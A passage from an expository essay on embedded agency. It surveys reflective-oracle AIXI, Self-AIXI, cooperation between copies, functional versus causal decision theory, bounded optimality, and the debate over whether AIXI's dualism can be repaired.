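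*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Bayesian players who know the game and hold these beliefs meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition in any computable repeated game, so their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, players who care almost only about the current round come to show heads about half the time. The 2016 paper stated a similar result without constructing the set, and wrongly assumed that the players must know that their opponents are Bayesian.

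If the players don't know the game, a bad prior can still make them play badly. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but each has a dogmatic prior, under which changing its behavior would probably end its rewards permanently. Neither player tests this belief, even though both priors have a grain of truth.

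Thompson sampling, which acts on hypotheses picked at random, avoids this. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents in a computable game use it, the probability that each is playing within any given margin of its best response approaches 100%, even if the agents don't initially know that other players exist. But a best response is only the best available from the agent's present position, so an agent in a trap can still meet this standard.

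Earlier theorems had suggested that no large set of strategies could have a grain of truth. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for example, considered games in which each payoff changes by a small random amount. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal values, so a player who always takes the better one doesn't randomize. In matching pennies, an opponent who learned to predict such a player would beat it every time, so the players can't all be rational and learn to predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues answer that payoffs in their games are computable and so can't change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal.

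This reply is valid, but it means the good results depend heavily on the oracle. All the players must also share the same oracle, even though there are many reflective oracles and two of them can disagree about a program that never prints anything. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming a shared oracle for separate players. They consider the assumption more sensible when one agent uses the oracle to predict both the world and itself.

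### Self-AIXI plans one step ahead

AIXI works out what it would do in every possible future. People usually don't, and they may make a plan without knowing whether they will follow it. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which has a prior over policies as well as over environments. It learns about its own policy by observing its actions. At each step it compares only the actions available now, and assumes it will then behave as its model of itself predicts.

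Suppose the agent can take 4 points now or walk on to a second choice between 10 points and nothing. If it predicts a 50% chance that it would take the 10, it values walking on at 5, so it walks on. At the second choice, it compares 10 with nothing and takes the 10. If this happens repeatedly, its model of itself will come to predict this, and it will value walking on at nearly 10. By looking one step ahead each time, the agent has come to act as if it had planned two steps ahead. The same process can extend to three or more steps.

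But if the agent starts by predicting 30%, walking on is worth only 3, so the agent takes the 4 points and may never discover what it would have done at the second choice. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's, but their proof needs a condition that excludes cases like this one. Meulemans and colleagues showed that Solomonoff-type priors don't satisfy the condition. Agents can do without the condition if they plan further ahead as they get older.

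The proof also assumed that Self-AIXI's real policy is among the policies it considers. Catt et al. hadn't shown this for any particular set of policies. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. independently filled this gap using reflective oracles.

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. When it acts, it learns something about its policy but nothing about its environment, even if the environment contains an exact copy of it.

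### A universe that includes the agent

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by making each hypothesis a "universe" that includes the agent's own policy. Joint AIXI has hypotheses of this kind too, but its own universe isn't among them. A reflective oracle makes it possible to include that universe. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that there is an alternative to the oracle, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypotheses can consult. They call the framework "embedded universal predictive intelligence".

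Like joint AIXI, the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Meulemans and colleagues say such an agent behaves as if its actions decided which universe it lives in.

One approach is to assume that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability, called a "grain of uncertainty". The agent then never has to divide zero by zero when it considers an action it won't take. But Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic ray example shows that an agent can still reach an absurd conclusion about an action it gives only a tiny probability of taking.

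### Playing against a copy

The main new results are about games between similar agents. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that knows its opponent is an exact copy can reason that both will make the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates.

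Agents can also come to cooperate without knowing at the start that they are copies. Suppose two identical agents play many rounds and care only about the current one, so neither fears retaliation. Each starts with a probability α that its opponent is a copy. Otherwise, it thinks, the opponent has an unrelated strategy. Cooperating with a copy gains one point compared with defecting, and cooperating with an unrelated opponent loses one point, so an agent cooperates once it thinks a copy is more likely than not. After *k* rounds in which both have defected,

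$$P(\text{copy})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

where *mₖ* is the chance that an unrelated strategy would have defected in all those rounds. For example, let α be 10%, and suppose that 5% of unrelated strategies always defect and the rest are like coin tosses.

| Rounds so far | *mₖ* | P(copy) | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 28.8% | 28% | Defect |
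| 3 | 16.9% | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were 4%, the probability of a copy would never reach 46%, and they would always defect.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favoring simple universes supports a large α, because a universe with two identical agents has a description only about half as long as one with two different agents. If each agent takes 100 bits to describe and "the other one is a copy" takes 10, the copy universe needs 110 bits, while a universe with a particular unrelated opponent needs 200. But there are far more possible unrelated opponents than copies, and their small weights add up. Since "copy" takes 10 bits, α is probably only about one in a thousand. "Always defect" is also a simple strategy, so whether the agents cooperate could depend on whether "copy" or "always defect" is shorter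 in the chosen programming language.

If two agents have something in common, each can also use what it knows about itself to predict the other in a situation that neither has met before. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, averaged over the universes in its prior, an agent that takes such connections into account predicts at least as well as one that ignores them.

### New kinds of equilibrium

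Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because that concept assumes one player can change its strategy while the other's stays the same. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents know each other's policies and share a single account of how those policies are connected. They use this account to work out what would follow from an action that none of them expects. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is an embedded equilibrium for some such account, but some embedded equilibria, such as mutual cooperation between copies, aren't Nash equilibria.

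If the agents' true universe is among their hypotheses, their behavior in a repeated game approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also share a prior, it approaches an embedded equilibrium.

These results are much less informative when the agents don't know how the rewards work. Meulemans and colleagues proved that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. An agent that always takes five dollars instead of ten can believe that taking the ten would be a disaster, and it will never see evidence to the contrary. The embedded equilibrium is stricter, but it requires an account of how the policies are connected, and much of the difficulty of the five-and-ten problem is finding the right account.

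In this more general setting, an agent that doesn't consider itself part of the world can also learn to cooperate with its copy if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its moves. It will then wrongly believe that its own cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues call this hypothesis ad hoc and say that it is harder to justify than the hypothesis of an identical agent. But a program that copies a move is very short, so even ordinary AIXI would give it a fair amount of weight. An agent that predicts itself does, however, have a more accurate reason to cooperate.

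### Which of Emmy's problems remain?

Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, and her world may contain a second robot with the same code. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can reason sensibly about the second robot. But like reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI, they choose from a fixed list of actions, take turns with the environment and receive their reward through a fixed channel. Their hypotheses generate actions and percepts directly, so the theory doesn't need a way to locate the agent among particles, whereas infra-Bayesian physicalism does.

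Emmy is also too small to hold a complete model of her world. Reflective oracles restore realizability by making the agent as powerful as the worlds it considers, so they don't help an agent that can't store a complete model of even one. Logical inductors and infra-Bayesian agents fit her situation better, because they can use hypotheses about only part of the world.

Her third problem is whether to trust a changed version of herself. Reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider a serious limitation because it makes it unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself. An agent that can already compute everything it needs has no reason to build a faster successor.

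Emmy's parts can also break, and whether an agent foresees the harm can depend on how it plans. Suppose an anvil would leave a robot able only to press left. The model of Meulemans and colleagues can include a universe in which this happens. But their fully optimal agent ignores its predictions about its own actions when it plans. It assumes that it will choose the best action at every future step, so it may underestimate the damage, as AIXI does. The version that plans one step ahead uses those predictions, so it could predict that its choices after the anvil would be poor. Self-AIXI could do the same, since it also predicts its own actions. None of these theories covers parts that work against each other, because each describes the agent as a single policy.

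People disagree about whether reflective AIXI counts as embedded. In an online discussion of *Embedded Agency*, one commenter argued that it does, because such agents reach a Nash equilibrium against each other and differ from real agents only in having no resource limits. Another replied that Demski and Garrabrant seem to include those limits in what they mean by "embedded". Demski and Garrabrant write that embedded agents are not Bayesian and need updates that use limited resources and allow for logical uncertainty. Reflective AIXI is Bayesian and has no such limits. Meulemans and colleagues exclude it because it treats its own policy as separate from its environment.

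Reflective AIXI isn't embedded if that means being smaller than the world and made of the same parts, as Emmy is. The commenter who replied suggested that people may want two things from a theory of embedded rationality. One is a theory that applies to agents as powerful as the ones it describes, which reflective AIXI provides. The other is a theory that also applies to agents with very little computing power. Reflective AIXI can be used to explain why reflective AIXI itself is well designed, but not to judge whether a real robot is.

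## Is the ideal a decision, a policy or a program?

Cole Wyeth argues in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* that people debating ideal rationality are often answering different questions. To judge whether a real robot is well designed, we have to compare designs, but AIXI is defined by comparing only ways of behaving.

| Question | What the world can respond to | Proposed answers |
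|---|---|---|
| What is the best decision? | What the agent does | Causal decision theory, AIXI |
| What is the best policy? | Also what the agent would do in other situations | Functional decision theory |
| What is the best design? | Anything about the agent, including its code and hardware | Bounded optimality, space-time embedded intelligence |

AIXI's formula compares whole policies, but AIXI belongs in the first row because its environments respond only to its actions. Wyeth thinks of the rows as rungs on a ladder. The theory of the best decision makes the most simplifying assumptions and has also led to the most theorems and the most working technology, including reinforcement learning.

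### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of a conflict between the first two questions is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right about such choices 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to leave the $1,000 behind, and she has now gone.

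Causal decision theory values an action by what it causes, and your choice can't change what is already in the box.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case, so a causal reasoner takes both. But if we compare the two policies before the predictor fills the box, we get

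$$\begin{aligned}\text{one box:}&\quad 0.99\times\$1{,}000{,}000=\$990{,}000\\ \text{both boxes:}&\quad 0.01\times\$1{,}000{,}000+\$1{,}000=\$11{,}000\end{aligned}$$

The policy of taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Both calculations are correct. Wyeth thinks that anyone designing an agent for a world full of such predictors should make it take one box, but Wyeth would take both if sure of not being in a simulation. The predictor may have made her prediction by running a copy of you. If you think there is a 50% chance that you are the copy, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing her to put in the million and a 50% chance of costing you $1,000. A causal reasoner who cares about the real person's money therefore also takes one box, for an average gain of $499,500.

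### Choosing the output of a function

Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box, because having done so would be good news. But it goes wrong in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. There it recommends that people who would enjoy smoking abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion, even though abstaining can't remove it.

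Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a rule that takes one box and also smokes. Two calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, although neither affects the other, because they compute the same function. Similarly, an agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it both depend on the agent's decision function. The lesion doesn't depend on that function. Here are the causal and functional rules side by side:

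$$\begin{aligned}\text{causal:}&\quad \arg\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[V\mid do(\text{my action}=a)\big]\\ \text{functional:}&\quad \arg\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[V\mid do(\text{my decision function's output}=a)\big]\end{aligned}$$

*V* is the value of the outcome, and *do* means we set one item and recalculate only what depends on it. Setting the action to "take one box" leaves the contents of the opaque box unchanged, but setting the function's output also changes the prediction, and therefore the contents.

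To use the second formula, we need a map of everything that depends on the function's output. Scientists have methods for inferring causes from observations and experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no method for inferring this kind of dependence, and call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that this problem has a solution. If the function outputs "take both", then supposing that it outputs "take one" is supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including both that the box is full and that it is empty.

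William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* raises the further problem that there may be no fact about whether a predictor runs the same function as you. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or its makers may use the sign to mark positive numbers, and MacAskill thinks no further fact settles which function it computes. He calls functional decision theory a "promissory note". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which presented the theory to academic philosophers in the *Journal of Philosophy*, still relies on this kind of dependence between agent and predictor.

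### When the best policy is a terrible decision

Suppose a blackmailer has a program that will publish your secret, at a cost to you of $1,000,000, unless you pay her $1,000. She starts the program and sends you a letter only if she predicts that you will pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is cheaper than refusing. But people who would pay always get the letter, so a policy of paying costs $1,000. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs an average of only $900. An agent following functional decision theory would therefore refuse, even after getting the letter. If her error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

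In MacAskill's more extreme example, you can take the left box, which contains a bomb that will burn you to death, or pay $100 to take the empty right box. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box, and she is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. An agent following functional decision theory takes the left box, because agents who would do so save $100 and almost never find a bomb in it.

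This objection is convincing if functional decision theory is meant to identify the best decision, since you can see the bomb and know what it will do, but it is much weaker if the theory is meant to identify the best policy to adopt before the prediction, when the risk of death is one in a trillion trillion. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether they are assessing acts, agents or decision procedures.

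Schwarz accepts that an engineer might want an agent that refuses blackmail, but thinks there is another way to build one. A causal reasoner with enough pride would rather have its secret published than give in. A causal reasoner that cared as much about its clone's sentence as its own would cooperate with the clone in a Prisoner's Dilemma. So the best design for a particular world may use an ordinary decision theory and unusual goals.

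### A predictor that reads the code

Now suppose the predictor pays $1,000,000 to any agent whose program is in Java and nothing to one in C++. Two programs in these languages could make the same choice in every possible situation, but only the Java one would get the money. No rule for choosing actions and no policy can help the C++ program. If the predictor paid for C++ instead, the best program would be in C++, so the designer can't work out which to write without knowing about the predictor.

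Soares gives a less artificial example, in which an agent negotiates with someone who can read its code. To prove that it will keep a promise, the agent might need to visibly run a certain program. An agent like AIXI couldn't learn to do this, because none of its hypotheses allows the environment to respond to how it computes its actions.

Wyeth replies that such situations almost never occur and that people would do badly in them too. If a doctor would cure you only when a brain scan showed a certain pattern, you could at most try to think the right sort of thoughts. Wyeth suggests giving an AI the same ability by letting it choose some of its own computations the way it chooses its actions. Its developers could also keep its code secret.

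Wyeth thinks that if an environment can use an agent's code without running it, the problem belongs to engineering rather than decision theory, and the details of the world matter more than general principles. Wyeth therefore suspects there may be no clean decision theory for embedded agents. On this view, functional decision theory has no precise formulation because its supporters apply methods for choosing policies to problems about design.

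The Java example supports Wyeth's doubts about a general decision theory, but Wyeth's diagnosis of what is wrong with functional decision theory is less convincing. The theory lacks an account of what depends on the agent's decision function, and this is already a problem in Newcomb's original puzzle, where the predictor cares only about behaviour. In a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth also traces the theory's main difficulties to the indirect, non-causal effects of actions. Wyeth is fairly convinced there that functional decision theory is correct for the problems it covers, but thinks it beats causal decision theory in very few of them, mostly those involving simple programs that someone can copy exactly.

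### Which problems are fair?

One reply to the Java example is that it is unfair. Orseau and Ring point out that once environments contain the agent's code, there is an environment for any agent that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic imagines a government that tortures everyone who accepts functional decision theory. The reply given there is that we could invent a similar punishment for the followers of any theory, so such an example can't count against one theory in particular.

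Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because your reasons for taking one box don't affect the outcome. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly starts with problems in which a predictor can simulate your actions but knows nothing about your decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory is best in every problem, but they hope that some theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem. They haven't been able to think of an intuitively fair problem where functional decision theory loses.

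Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example of why fairness is hard to define. Fiona follows functional decision theory, and someone with a copy of her punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but Fiona can never avoid it, while agents who follow other theories might. Putnam's contrarian program uses the same trick. They think we should compare Fiona's result with how another agent does against a copy of *itself*, but they don't know how to find the matching problem in general.

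Schwarz objects that each theory's supporters can define fairness in their own favour. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends on what is in the box, which you can't control. If "depends on" means "is correlated with", evidential decision theory will often do best. Schwarz sees no independent definition by which functional decision theory always does best.

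Even a perfect definition of fairness would exclude much of what makes Emmy's position difficult. If she overheats because her program is inefficient, or an anvil falls on the part of her that plans, the outcome depends on more than her choices. A theory that did best on every fair problem would be a good theory of policies, but we couldn't use it to work out how to build her.

### Exact definitions of the best program

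We can also accept that the best program depends on the world and define it anyway. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defined the ideal for a particular machine *M*:

$$\text{best program}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}\;\sum_{E}p(E)\,U(l,M,E)$$

*L*ᴍ is the set of programs the machine can run, *p*(*E*) is the designer's probability for environment *E*, and *U* is the value of everything that happens if program *l* runs on *M* in that environment. A slow program acts late, so the formula takes thinking time into account. A chess program that always found the perfect move might take 10^50 times too long and lose every game on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold a finite number of different programs, about 2 to the power of 67 million, so at least one of them must have the best expected result under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

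Russell and Subramanian also discuss a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters. Suppose it can use any of these methods:

| Method | Time needed | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Careful | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Thorough | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the best program uses the single most valuable method that finishes in time. With 6 seconds per letter, that is the careful method, and with 3 seconds it is the quick one. If the machine's speed doubles, the thorough method takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the best choice for the 6-second deadline. They also define a weaker standard that depends less on the machine, modelled on the way complexity theory ignores constant-factor differences in speed.

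Their environments still respond only to the agent's actions, so they can't reward Java or damage the machine. Orseau and Ring remove this boundary. In their theory of space-time embedded intelligence, the agent starts as a string of bits, π₁, inside a world that runs it and can change it:

$$\begin{aligned}\pi^{*}&=\arg\max_{\pi_1\text{ of at most }\tilde l\text{ bits}}V(\pi_1)\\ V(\pi_{1:t-1})&=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]\end{aligned}$$

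Here ρ is the probability that the world turns the agent's bits into π*ₜ* at step *t*, given their history so far. *u* measures how much the designers value that history, and γ*ₜ* is the weight they give to step *t*. The designers are willing to write a program of at most *l̃* bits. After the first step, the world alone determines how long the program is and how much computation it gets.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The designers choose the starting pattern for a small square and want one part of it, the agent's "heart", to survive as long as possible. Other patterns may drift in and destroy it. The best starting pattern is the one whose heart has the longest expected survival, whether through reasoning or in some other way.

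This avoids the five-and-ten problem, because no agent inside the grid has to work out what would happen if it acted differently. Orseau and Ring calculate the value of every starting program and pick the one with the highest value, whether or not it reasons about itself.

### What the exact definitions cost

Both definitions depend on the designer's beliefs about the world, just as AIXI depends on a prior. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ for our own universe. Both definitions also depend on what runs the program. Wyeth expects the best agent for the Game of Life to look completely different from the best agent for our universe, and notes that the best program for one computer may not run on another. Wyeth says space-time embedded intelligence doesn't seem to have inspired any algorithms. Methods that evolve programs in simulated worlds may come closest in practice,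 but Wyeth thinks they have fallen well behind the best alternatives.

The standard also belongs to the designer, and the program that best meets it need not represent it or even be intelligent. Wyeth suggests that if the world is about to flood, the best thing to build may be a boat. Russell and Subramanian discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

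So exact definitions of the best program for an embedded agent already exist, which refutes the claim that no exact ideal is possible. But most people who hope for a theory of rationality want to learn how to reason from it, and they can't learn that from these definitions, just as we can't learn how to play chess from the exact description "the strongest chess program that fits in 8 megabytes".

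The definitions also assume a designer who can compare all the programs from outside the world. Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are part of the world too. If Emmy is choosing a new program for herself, she has to estimate what would happen if she installed each candidate, including the ones she will reject. An observer outside her world could use Orseau and Ring's formula to rank the candidates, but Emmy has to choose from inside it, and she could go wrong just as she could when choosing between five dollars and ten.

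## Is AIXI's dualism a fixable defect or a sign that the approach is misguided?

Everyone in this debate agrees that AIXI is outside its world. Some researchers want to repair it. Others want the same kind of theory but would build it from different mathematics, and others think that looking for such a theory is a mistake, or at least a poor use of time. Their choice depends mostly on how they answer three questions:

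1. Is there an exact ideal for embedded agents?
2. Can we reach it by extending AIXI?
3. Would it tell us anything about real systems?

If there is no exact ideal of agency for agents that are part of their world, AIXI can't be an early version of it, and the dualism is a sign that the approach is misguided. If there is such an ideal and we can reach it from AIXI, the dualism is a defect we can repair. If there is one but we can't reach it from AIXI, we should keep the aim and replace the formalism. Even if we could reach the ideal, we might learn nothing from it about real systems, and then AI safety researchers would have little reason to look for it.

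Orseau and Ring have already given an exact definition of an ideal agent that is part of its world, but nobody can learn from it how to reason. People disagree about whether there is a more helpful definition.

| Who | Is there an ideal? | Can we reach it from AIXI? | Would it help with real systems? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and Wyeth | Yes, for unlimited computing power | Probably | Yes | Repair AIXI |
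| Garrabrant and Demski | They hope for a similar understanding | AIXI is mainly an inspiration | Yes | Replace the formalism |
| Kosoy | Yes | Not without new mathematics | Yes | Replace the formalism |
| Shah | Perhaps | Not the main issue | Probably not in time | Abandon the aim, for AI safety |
| Ngo, 2018–2020 | Probably not | No | Very little | Abandon the aim |
| Ngo, since 2025 | Probably | No | Yes | Replace the formalism |

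Some of these placements are rough. Hutter advises Wyeth's doctoral research, and the arguments for repair come mostly from Wyeth. In *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts, Wyeth proposes to state AIXI's supposed limitations rigorously within its own theory, and expects that many can be repaired within that theory or won't arise in practice. Wyeth once advertised rebuttals to almost all criticisms of AIXI, but later called that a drastic overstatement and accepted that many are roughly correct, though too informal.

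Wyeth has since moved closer to Kosoy, who told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism was invented to deal with the failure of realizability. Wyeth now doubts that realizability ever holds for embedded agents in our universe, and suspects that Bayesian reasoning isn't a complete theory of intelligence. But Wyeth still endorses Bayesian reasoning when we can write down a reasonable list of hypotheses that includes the truth.

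Demski and Garrabrant call AIXI "a bit of a foil" as well as an inspiration. Shah mainly objects that real AI systems are too many levels above any theory of ideal agents.

### Dragging the ideal down to earth

In 2020 Demski and Ngo argued about whether an idealised theory is a good place to start. Demski said that MIRI's researchers had begun with idealised rationality and were trying to make it more realistic, which is why reflective oracles still need infinite computing power and logical inductors need an enormous amount. Ngo replied that this wouldn't get far if the starting point was incoherent, and that if AIXI wasn't useful to study, AIXItl probably wasn't either.

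AIXItl is Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get. A program could output any number as its estimate, so AIXItl first searches for proofs and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it takes the action with the highest estimate.

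AIXItl takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps per cycle. If *l* is only 100 bits and each program runs for one second, it needs about 4 × 10²² years to choose an action.

Ngo admitted to knowing almost nothing about AIXItl, and Demski thought it a poor example of the method, like trying to "stuff an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". Logical induction is also computable, but its inventors solved new problems while developing it, such as how a reasoner can have sensible beliefs about its own beliefs. AIXItl does not address embeddedness, because it keeps AIXI's fixed channels and needs far more time than any program it considers.

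Demski's main evidence for the method was probability theory, which began with gambling games. The rule of choosing the bet with the highest expected winnings is an idealisation, and it can be bad advice. Suppose you can repeatedly bet any share of your money, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting everything on heads each time gives the highest expected wealth, about 6.2 times your starting money after ten rounds, but you have a 99.4% chance of being broke by then. Kelly's rule instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which here means betting a fifth of your money each time. This repair still maximises an expected value and changes only the quantity being averaged.

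This is a good answer to the claim that idealised theories are useless, but Ngo's objection was to incoherent ones. Expected winnings were well defined from the start, and so is AIXI for an agent outside its world. Probability theory is weak evidence about whether "the best agent" still means anything when the agent is inside its world, because a gambler at a roulette wheel is almost in Alexei's position. The gambler knows every possible outcome, and the wheel doesn't respond to the gambler's reasoning.

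### Is the ideal one level too high?

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, one part of the online version of *Embedded Agency*, went further than Ngo and argued that we can't reasonably want a theory like AIXI that applies to embedded agents.

Ideal theories usually recommend searching through all the strategies that real agents can carry out and following whichever does best, or following an average weighted by performance. But real agents usually can't carry out this rule because it is too demanding. For example, Solomonoff's prior combines all computable predictors but isn't computable itself. A logical inductor defeats all polynomial-time traders but can't run in polynomial time. AIXItl picks from programs that take *t* steps but needs vastly more than *t* steps to do so.

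A real agent is one member of *S*. If it benefits from averaging several models or preferring simple ones, it does so within that one strategy. The ideal shows only what an agent could gain by doing so on an impossible scale. The commenter compared the ideal to the rule "consult every chess player and weight their advice by their results". A very strong player will make similar moves without even approximately following the rule.

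One reply was that computers play chess well by approximating an impossible ideal. Perfect play requires a search through every continuation, and a program that looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning is quite good. The commenter answered that an ideal has many approximations, and the ideal can't explain why some are better than others. The commenter's illustration was that different series add up to π. Here are two of them:

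$$4\left(1-\tfrac13+\tfrac15-\dots\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{12}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{3\cdot3}+\tfrac{1}{5\cdot 3^2}-\dots\right)$$

| Terms added | Series on the left | Series on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0000 | 3.4641 |
| 5 | 3.3397 | 3.1426 |
| 10 | 3.0418 | 3.1416 |

Two series can both approach π even though one is much more accurate after ten terms, so their shared limit can't explain the difference. Likewise, we can't tell whether a program is any good on a laptop from knowing that it would turn into AIXI if it had unlimited computing power.

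I find no convincing reply to this as an objection to using AIXI as a design.

This objection is weaker when AIXI is used to establish limits. Another commenter pointed out that people zip files every day even though no program can losslessly compress every file. That theorem explains why some files won't shrink, even though it doesn't help anyone write a zip program.

The objection also doesn't apply to standards that put the ideal under the same limits as the agents. Under bounded optimality, the best program is by definition one that the machine can run, although finding it may be impossible in practice. The commenter accepted that a useful ideal would need limits like these and would be a very different sort of theory. This supports replacing AIXI's formalism, but not yet giving up on an exact theory of ideal agency.

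### How small a patch?

Wyeth has guessed that "some embarrassingly small modification of AIXI" will overcome, or at least patch, the problems of embeddedness. One reason is that people were dualists for thousands of years before materialism became common. Evolution must have patched the problem, for example with pain, but apparently not very thoroughly, and people discovered neuroscience anyway. Wyeth adds that conscious belief may be the wrong level for describing how people reason.

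The history of belief in souls is good evidence that an agent can survive with a false theory of itself. But the believers also knew that wine impairs judgement and that a blow to the head can end it. In this respect they were more like Emmy than AIXI, which can't learn such things because none of its hypotheses lets the world change how AIXI chooses.

Pain is also only a partial fix. Engineers could give AIXI a low reward whenever its body suffers minor damage, and it would learn to avoid fires. That wouldn't protect it from something that damages its reasoning without causing pain, as some drugs do to people. Pain in animals also evolved through trial and error across countless animals, many of which died.

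Wyeth's other reason is that the standard way of training language models doesn't address embeddedness, yet many people expect agents built from these models to become AGI. No other major approach to machine learning seems close to solving the philosophical problems either. Wyeth asks why, if we expect roboticists to work around these problems, we shouldn't expect small patches to AIXI to do the same.

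A system can learn to handle a problem that its training method doesn't address. Evolution produced us without a theory of embeddedness. A language model learns from text about computers, data centres and other language models, so it can represent the possibility that someone will retrain it or switch it off. The success of language models shows that developers can build capable agents without a theory of embeddedness. But AIXI may still need more than a small patch, because it rules out from the start some of what a language model can learn from its data.

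Researchers have had to make substantial changes to repair AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues can include the agent's true universe among its hypotheses, but only with a reflective oracle or a similarly uncomputable predictor, and their agent still isn't smaller than its world. So far, AIXI's trouble predicting equally powerful agents looks repairable, but its size looks like a reason to use something else, since its optimality comes from being more powerful than every world it considers.

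### Were dualistic designs a distraction?

In an older online discussion of dualistic agents, one participant hoped that dualism might make an AI safer. An AI that wanted more computing power might notice its own computer, reprogram it for some other purpose and destroy itself, like a fuse blowing. Another was more worried that dualistic designs would never become general intelligences. Researchers who cared about clean, understandable designs would then waste their time on them, and a project with an ugly design would succeed first, with dangerous results.

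The part about ugly designs has held up well. By late 2026, agents built from language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In autumn 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and OpenAI's AI found the exponent of matrix multiplication. Nobody derived these systems from AIXI. The best-known direct approximation of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned various simple games from scratch but is weak by comparison.

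The participant's claim about dualism is harder to judge. Developers train language models through fixed input and output channels, so if that makes a design dualistic, the prediction was wrong. But the participant made an exception for cases where a largely automatic search, like evolution, finds agents that overcome the dualism of their design, and training a neural network is arguably such a search. Heavy computing requirements have also held back AIXI's approximations, and would do so even if the agent really were outside its world.

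Few people seem to have been distracted by AIXI. Wyeth describes academic work on it as sparse and complains that most agent foundations researchers build their own mathematical tools instead.

In July 2026 Wyeth and a colleague announced AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that treats AIXI as the theoretical limit of what AI can do. Its founders believe that agents which keep learning and plan far ahead will become more like some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They say this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and list as an open question how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves.

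A commenter on the announcement found it plausible that we can define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to think that the systems companies build will approach it. AIXI takes its reward as given and maximises it. Developers use rewards as a signal to get the behaviour they want, usually in short episodes, and they have a strong incentive to keep using methods in which the signal works.

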